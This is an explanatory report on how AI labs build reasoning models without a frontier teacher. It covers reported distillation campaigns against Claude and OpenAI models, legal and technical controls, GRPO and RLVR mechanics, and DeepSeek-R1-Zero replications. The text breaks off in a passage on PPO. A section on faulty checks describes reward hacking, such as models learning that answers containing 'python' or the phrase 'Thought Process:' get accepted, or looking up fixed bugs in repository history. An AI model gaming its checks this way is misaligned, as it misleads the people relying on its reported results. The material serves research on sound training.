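# Rebuilding AI reasoning ability without a frontier teacher: reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, self-generated data and the limits of distillation controls

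## What would a rival lose without access to frontier outputs?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, step by step, before it gives a final answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, makes such models much better at mathematics, programming and science than models that answer at once. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1 and let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

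Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Most come from a few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access over the internet but keep the weights private. Customers see only the text a model returns, but that text can still be used to train another model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs or judgements of another (the teacher) is called distillation. During 2026 the American companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of distilling frontier models on a vast scale, and they have been assembling distillation controls, a mix of contractual, technical and legal measures, to stop it. The effect of these controls depends on how much of a modern reasoning model's ability comes from a teacher.

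### Where another lab's model can enter training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token better. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage plausibly but does not yet follow instructions or reason at length. Many developers then add mid-training, in which the model goes on predicting text, but from a smaller mixture with far more mathematics, code and worked solutions. During the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers to chosen questions. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. When an automatic check decides which attempts succeeded, for instance by comparing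 a final number with the known answer or by running a program against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Another lab's model can help at every stage of training. The Washington think tank CNAS distinguished four uses in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A lab can ask the teacher for synthetic scenarios, tasks and solutions to use anywhere from pretraining to SFT. It can collect the teacher's reasoning traces and train its own model to imitate them. It can have the teacher clean data, either by removing duplicates and junk before pretraining or by catching subtle errors in SFT examples. It can also use the teacher as a grader during reinforcement learning, which matters little for sums but a great deal for work that no simple program can mark, such as translating a whole codebase into another programming language. Anthropic described another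 use in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which labs prompt its model, Claude, to produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

CNAS argued that these uses compound. After good SFT, a model solves more problems during RLVR, so it learns from harder ones, and the developer can use the resulting solutions in the next round of pretraining. A lab with a stronger teacher improves more in each round. The argument is sound, but it shows only that a stronger teacher speeds up progress. The leading lab has to improve without one because it has no better model to copy. Even at the frontier, though, independence is relative. Elon Musk testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

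### Text, probabilities and two kinds of independence

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher's full probability distribution over tokens. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and then draws one. If the teacher gives token v probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), classical distillation trains the student to reduce the sum, over all tokens v, of p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. A lab that has only the teacher's text sees only the token x that the teacher drew, so it trains the student to reduce −log q(x). Averaged over the teacher's draws, the two quantities differ only by a constant that the student cannot affect, so the same student minimizes both. But a single draw carries much less information than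 the full distribution. If the teacher was split 60 to 40 between two ways of continuing a proof, the text shows only the one it drew, so a lab needs more text than it would if it had the probabilities.

Closed services rarely expose full token probabilities. The industry body Frontier Model Forum explained in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a company distilling its own model, or an openly licensed one, can train on the teacher's probabilities and internal activations, while an outsider usually has only the outputs. An outside lab therefore can't use most methods in which the teacher scores every token of the student's own attempts, unless it holds the teacher's weights.

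Here, a model is teacher-free if its developer used no outputs deliberately collected from another developer's model. The developer may use its own models and data. A model is strictly teacher-free if its developer also removed other models' text from the pretraining data. The web has filled with machine-written text since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A lab that trains on a recent crawl can still be teacher-free by not querying anyone else's model, but to be strictly teacher-free it would have to remove that text, which may be impossible.

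Companies that claim independence from a rival's model seldom specify whether they avoided only training on its answers or also using it for filtering and grading. A denial of distillation may cover only the first. Indirect inheritance makes these claims even harder to interpret. CNAS pointed out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed what it took from an American model and released the result, other developers can distil from that release freely. A lab at the end of such a chain may never have sent a query to an American company.

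### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, targeting agentic coding (long programming tasks that a model completes on its own) and software tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, covering tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and image interpretation, and later targeted reasoning traces. DeepSeek accounted for only a little over 150,000, but these were the most closely related to reasoning. They covered varied reasoning tasks, step-by-step explanations of finished answers, and grading against written criteria, which used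 Claude as the source of reward for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also collected inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compared this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole SFT dataset of DeepSeek's R1 held 6.4 billion, and concluded that the exchanges would far exceed that dataset even if the three companies had divided them. But the companies' shares were uneven. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, its share was between about 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's SFT dataset. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, pointed out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges yet was among the strongest of China's developers. Volume is also a poor guide to benefit,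 since a few thousand good reasoning traces, or a few thousand grades at the right moment, may help more than millions of routine coding requests.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators tied to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, had run nearly 29 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to a wire report carried by WDEZ, a US radio station. The Alibaba-linked operators sought Claude's reasoning transcripts, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic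 Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted seven campaigns since February and described a different pattern at DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi, which fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its responses.

OpenAI's accusation, on 30 September, involved far smaller numbers. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the working that it withholds from users. OpenAI had seen 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time it shut the operation down. It attributed a core cluster to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that it published no technical evidence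 for this.

The US government made the broadest claim. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They inferred that distillation was "the core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support because a company could use a teacher heavily and still be able to manage without it.

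The advisory's details also fit R1 poorly. The agencies listed twelve models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and its base model, V3. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August or September 2025, more than half a year after R1, so they can have contributed only to later versions. The only listed models that could have contributed to the original R1 belong to the GPT-4 family, and those are not reasoning models. The skills the agencies listed for DeepSeek include legal work, creative writing and coaching, but not competition mathematics. The agencies also counted GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, although OpenAI had released that model for anyone to download. This does not clear the companies, and the agencies may hold evidence they did not publish. But the published case that distillation was the source of Chinese reasoning ability is weaker than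 the case that distillation took place.

Chinese sources openly confirm the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Another group, from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan, had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents and trained a smaller model to produce such plans. These documents show that distillation is routine in Chinese research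 and industry. The examples mostly concern small or specialised models, so they are weaker evidence of how the leading labs built their best ones.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised it with them in Chengdu in July, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, took a harder line, calling the accusations an attempt to kick away the ladder (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-run Global Times).

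### The controls and their legal footing

The oldest control on distillation is contractual. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic also offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. To enforce these rules, the companies look for patterns of use that suggest distillation, block accounts, verify customers more strictly and share warnings with one another. Anthropic is also developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for paying customers. The three US agencies similarly recommended subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive.

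Hiding the reasoning trace is a different kind of control because it applies to every customer. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as typical among companies with reasoning models. A student model given only a final answer has to find its own way to that answer, because it has no reasoning to imitate. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, lists protecting exact reasoning traces as one layer of defence, alongside model training, detection and enforcement.

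The law protects model outputs less than talk of theft suggests. Sokhansanj argued that copyright does not apply, because it does not protect text without a human author and distillation copies no software, and that patents do not fit either. Trade secret law protects information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, which hardly describes answers available to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj allowed that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning chains or token probabilities, but in July saw no evidence that they had. OpenAI's September account of an operation against its protected reasoning makes this exception relevant and may strengthen trade secret claims. Violating the terms of service is a breach of contract. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Van Buren v. United States (2021), it is generally not enough for liability under the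 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, though using false identities to get round a ban may be. Any illegality is therefore much clearer in how a distiller gains access than in what it does with the text.

The US government has begun to develop more specific measures. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, which found that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against US models. It outlined plans to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify distillers, list them publicly and sanction them. The bill is not law, and no vote by the full House has been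 reported. Critics object that it relies on violations of terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can rewrite at will, and that it requires too little evidence before the government lists an offender, according to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report. A separate bipartisan bill would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance against distillation attacks, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

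Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Moonshot, which has started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Reuters reporting in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot evidently values having a teacher, but the switch doesn't show that it needs one. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

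A direct test could settle whether the controls deprive rivals of something they cannot replace or only of a shortcut, but nobody outside the companies can run it. It would mean training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimated that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even if the model and data were available. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be because those skills are the easiest to distil or because Chinese labs spent their limited resources on commercially valuable skills. The better evidence comes from models whose developers worked without a teacher, or tried to.

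## How does reinforcement learning teach reasoning without a teacher?

A lab without a teacher needs another way to tell good reasoning from bad. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check on the final answer, so the lab needs problems but no worked solutions.

Formally, the aim is to find the weights θ that maximize the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a problem from the training set, y is an attempt by the model with weights θ, and r is the reward, usually 1 if the check accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. For a single problem, J is then the model's success rate. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that all variants of RLVR share this objective. The variants differ mainly in how they keep training stable.

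### One training step

The algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, and the starting point for many later ones, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each training step, the current model writes a group of G complete attempts, called rollouts, at every problem in a batch. It draws its tokens at random, so the attempts differ. For R1, DeepSeek used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A program then checks every attempt and gives attempt i a reward r_i. From these rewards the procedure computes an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than its group:

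A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (standard deviation of r_1, …, r_G)

Finally, the procedure adjusts the weights to make each token in an attempt more probable in its context if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. A success counts for more when it is rarer, so if only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the other seven.

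Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive idea or an irrelevant aside. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, the update also makes the sound steps before it less likely. These errors average out over many attempts, because sound steps appear more often in successful ones, but learning is slow. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this sparse signal with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempts and a teacher scores each token. A lab without a teacher lacks that denser signal, unless it can use one of its own models as the teacher.

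Generating rollouts is slow, so labs usually make several updates from each batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them over 16 updates. By the later updates, the model has drifted away from the version that wrote the rollouts, and clipping limits the drift. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each token, GRPO maximizes

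min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip moves ρ to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the expression stops growing once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before, so there is nothing to gain from pushing it further. With a negative advantage, it stops growing once the token's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. The original version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which some later versions omit.

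Clipping restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which reaches the limit at 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. New approaches to a problem often begin with an unlikely token, so the ByteDance team raised the upper bound on ρ from 1.2 to 1.28. Clipping does not apply when a token from a bad attempt has become more probable, or when one from a good attempt has become less probable, because the algorithm's designers wanted such mistakes to be easy to correct. Microsoft AI (2026) found that these cases sometimes caused very large jumps in the updates while it was training MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model built from a checkpoint with no prior exposure to reasoning traces, so it added a hard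 cap of 50 on ρ.

### The starting problem

If all 8 attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing if all 8 succeed, so it learns only from problems that it solves some of the time. The ByteDance team discarded uniform groups and kept sampling until it had a full batch of mixed ones. This raised its model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the changes the team made to plain GRPO.

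If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. With 16 rollouts, about 1.6% of groups contain a success when the model solves the problem 0.1% of the time, compared with about 81% when it solves the problem 10% of the time.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 | Groups of 128 |
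|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 12% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

A cold start is a small set of example traces that the model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. If it raises the success rate on a class of problems from 0.1% to 10%, about fifty times as many groups of 16 attempts contain something to learn from. A strong base model needs this help less. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without a cold start, already solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME when reinforcement learning began.

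The traces don't have to come from another lab, either. DeepSeek did use a cold start of a few thousand traces for R1, but mainly to make the model's reasoning pleasant to read. The company took correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, had human annotators rewrite some of them in a more conversational style, and used its own V3 model to rewrite more in the same way.

A teacher is harder to replace on problems that the model never solves. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave 2,000 competition problems to Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, which failed all 64 attempts at 147 of them. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, it still failed all eight test attempts at more than three quarters of the 147. When Zhu and Han showed the untrained model the first quarter of a solution from DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, it solved 34% of the problems within eight attempts, up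 from 2%. With the whole solution, it solved 85%. They then trained it with hints on 128 of these problems and withdrew the hints as it improved. It averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks, against 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports a similar effect with help drawn from the solutions of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A model that had failed every attempt at 98 problems then solved 78 of them at least once.

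*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Of 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts at the start, it solved about 65% at some point during training, without the method using an answer key. The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it eight times in a row, but only a 4% chance of failing it 64 times in a row. The eight-attempt filter therefore lets in many problems that the model could already solve occasionally. The 65% also counts any success during training, while Zhu and Han tested the model at fixed points. Together, the studies suggest that a model learns to solve problems just out of reach as it improves, but that some of the hardest problems remain unsolved, at least for small models in short runs.

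### Getting started without a teacher

The simplest substitute for a teacher is to start with easier problems. Training on them raises the model's success rate on harder ones, until it solves those often enough to learn from them too. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, newer AI companies and startups that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since those at 0% become learnable later, and retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

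Microsoft AI selected problems more strictly. Its model first made 16 attempts at each problem. If between 5% and 80% succeeded, it went on to 128 attempts, and Microsoft trained on the problem only if the final success rate was between 10% and 80%. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time would almost never pass. This filter saves a great deal of computing but requires a very large stock of problems.

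Larger groups also help, as the table shows, but at a success rate of 0.1% the model still needs 1,000 attempts on average for each success, whatever the group size. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes giving hard problems more attempts than the rest instead of enlarging every group. Another option is to learn from the failures. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed that a model's failed attempts showed more uncertainty in their opening tokens on problems it was close to solving than on problems that stayed unsolved. They used this to rank the attempts in all-wrong groups and penalize them by different amounts, so that the advantages were no longer all zero. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved rose by 10 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 6.6 on the 2025 one. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to three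 problems and two.

A lab can also begin without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the model makes many attempts at each problem, a program throws away the wrong ones, and the lab uses the correct ones for SFT. The improved model solves more problems and so supplies more examples for the next round. Zelikman and colleagues described this loop in 2022 and called it STaR, for Self-Taught Reasoner. It is a form of expert iteration, an older method from game-playing programs. In those programs, a slow search finds good moves, a neural network learns to imitate them, and the better network guides the next search. For a reasoning model, repeated sampling replaces the search.

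Rejection sampling is closely related to reinforcement learning. The gradient of the expected reward, meaning the direction in which to change the weights, is the average over attempts of the reward r(x, y) times the gradient of log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt y. When rewards are 0 or 1, wrong attempts contribute nothing, and each correct attempt contributes the same gradient as SFT on it would. GRPO also trains the model away from wrong attempts and keeps sampling new attempts as the model changes. Rejection sampling has an advantage when successes are rare, because the lab can store each one and train on it repeatedly.

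Large developers use both methods. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning traces from a partly trained R1 and used them for SFT before a second round of reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI trained fresh checkpoints on traces from its own runs to recover when a run collapsed and to carry progress over to newer base models. About a million traces were enough for a fresh checkpoint to match the model that generated them. Traces from several late stages of training gave better results than traces from the final stage alone. Adding more varied problems helped more than adding more solutions per problem. Including traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as using only correct ones.

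Once a lab has one successful reasoning model, it can use that model to generate the cold-start data for its next one. Losing access to frontier outputs would then bring back the starting problem only in kinds of work where the lab's models rarely succeed, such as long programming tasks.

### Problems, checkers and environments

The algorithm is public, but the lab has to supply problems with checkable answers. For R1, DeepSeek assembled 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Microsoft's post-training data included more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and over 160,000 coding questions, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. A lab can also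 have its models write more problems.

Every problem also needs a verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Even in mathematics this takes care, since 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer written differently. The ByteDance team avoided this problem by having a language model rewrite its questions so that every answer was a whole number. For instance, a question whose answer has the form (a + √b)/c would ask for a + b + c. Programming contest sites don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had its own V2.5 model write programs that generate test inputs. It then kept only the tests that known correct solutions passed and that caught known incorrect ones.

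For agentic work, the lab must build an environment for the model to act in, such as a code repository with failing tests, a working copy of a shopping site, or a spreadsheet program where it can click and type. A simple website copy costs around $20,000, according to figures Barber and Denain collected, and a faithful replica of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Running the checks also takes hardware. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), the expensive AI chips were nearly idle while ordinary processors verified each step of the proofs.

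### Faulty checks and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the verifier accepts. If a model can get a wrong answer accepted, training may teach it to do so. Researchers call this reward hacking. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a model might look up the solution online, or search a repository's history for the later version in which programmers fixed the bug.

Not every faulty verifier leads to hacking. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. The model learns more slowly but in the right direction, as long as a + b is below 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which researchers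 reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. That cut the difference to a fifth, but Qwen2.5-7B climbed from 5% to 72% on a standard mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. When they reversed half the rewards, the difference fell to zero and the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. However, a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so the formula does not explain every result.

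Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a flawed verifier rewarded wrong answers that contained "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. In a different study, which used a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. DeepSeek had seen learned graders fail this way and used only fixed rules to reward R1's reasoning.

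Fixed rules for checking answers work best in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers there almost never accept a wrong answer and reject about 7–14% of correct ones. On general science questions, the checkers reject 42–65% of correct answers, which deprives the model of much of its training signal. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

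The simplest defence is to test the verifier for exploitable errors before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means feeding the verifier many odd inputs to see which wrong answers it accepts. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, tighter graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing honest successes. The lab must also keep checking during training, because a hack and a real solution earn the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) establishes limits on how well hacking can be detected from the verifier's output alone, and proposes auditing some of the responses independently. So far its method has been shown to work only in a simple test setting, not in the training of a large model.

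Researchers disagree about where hacking comes from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts, one in which the model inherits hacking from its base model and one in which reinforcement learning amplifies a small amount of it. If a small amount is enough, learning from a teacher can be risky. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first imitated a set of traces, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models learned to hack without this imitation, but their real performance only levelled off. These samples are too small to settle the question, but they give labs that copy traces a reason to screen them.

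### Which of these limits progress?

Barber and Denain's interviewees rarely worried about the algorithm. They said that the most important quality of a task is resistance to reward hacking, and that the main bottleneck is producing more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks was not that hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have an interest in calling them scarce. Still, research on faulty verifiers supports their concern about quality, since a single exploitable flaw can ruin a training run that would have survived a large amount of random error.

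Microsoft's experience suggests that the engineering of long training runs is another limit. The company called stability a central challenge of starting without reasoning traces. Tiny numerical differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that updated the weights could build up until a run collapsed, and the damage was often present many steps before it showed. The ByteDance team's first attempt with plain GRPO scored only 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for a DeepSeek model trained from the same base. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

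A frontier model can ease some of this work. Anthropic reports that some labs in the distillation campaigns used Claude to write tasks and grade answers, so the controls deprive a rival of more than reasoning traces. But labs with a teacher still need quality control. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found defects in 62% of software tests written by language models. They found no published study of how faulty checks affect training on agentic tasks, and 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used Qwen models, rarely with more than 32 billion parameters. A lab training models on long agentic tasks must therefore work out much of the method for itself. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer SFT on finished examples because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

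## What did the open reasoning-model replications show?

The first public test of training a reasoning model without a teacher was DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released alongside R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it with RLVR directly from a base model, using no example reasoning traces. Other groups soon tried the same method on smaller open-weight models, and several published their code and data. These researchers were in roughly the position of a rival cut off from frontier outputs, though they worked on a much smaller scale.

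### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In a short instruction, it told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to use of the markers. DeepSeek gave no guidance on how to reason so that it could see which methods appeared.

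*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised it to 86.7%. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave 71.0% for single attempts instead of 77.9%, and both figures are cited. Today's frontier models solve nearly every AIME problem, so these scores now matter only as a measure of how much the training added.

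The run took 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Accuracy improved most on hard problems, rising from about 55% to 90% on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard benchmark.

R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, as the model went back over its own steps and tried other approaches. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this growth as spontaneous, and most of it probably was. But at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and the longer limit caused a jump in both accuracy and length.

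R1-Zero's gains were uneven compared with DeepSeek's V3, which the company made from the same base model by conventional methods. R1-Zero scored far higher on the AIME (77.9% against 39.2%), on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 59.1%), and on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench (50.0% against 36.2%). The two were almost level on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. R1-Zero scored far lower on following precise instructions (46.6% against 86.1%) and on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages (12.2% against 49.6%).

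R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read. The model mixed English and Chinese within one line of reasoning and often gave only a bare answer at the end. DeepSeek traced the mixing to V3-Base's pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not favor sticking to one of them.

### What the cold start changed

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and began with the cold start that it had derived from R1-Zero's solutions. It has given two accounts of why. The January paper said that the traces prevented an unstable early phase and led to better performance. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". The scores at each stage fit the later account better, at least for mathematics and science:

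| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| V3-Base after the cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| After SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

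After the cold start alone, the model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of traces. After all the later stages, R1 scored only two points above R1-Zero on the AIME and still scored below it on GPQA Diamond. The extra stages did improve general usefulness and programming, and the rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,444 to 2,029. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek also rewarded it for keeping to one, accepting a small loss in performance.

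### Replications on one base model

Few groups can afford to train a model the size of V3, and many instead used Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had also tried its method on this model. After more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, coding and science problems, DeepSeek's version solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 48.1% from the same base model with a very simple training method. The team came from Tsinghua University and StepFun, one of the companies that the US agencies later accused of distillation. They collected 129,000 problems, rewarded only correct answers, and dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model. After 1,100 updates, they selected 13,000 problems that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts and trained it on those for another 100 updates.

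Hu and colleagues also used a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. With the settings they chose, the advantage of the token at position t is simply

A_t = R − V(s_t)

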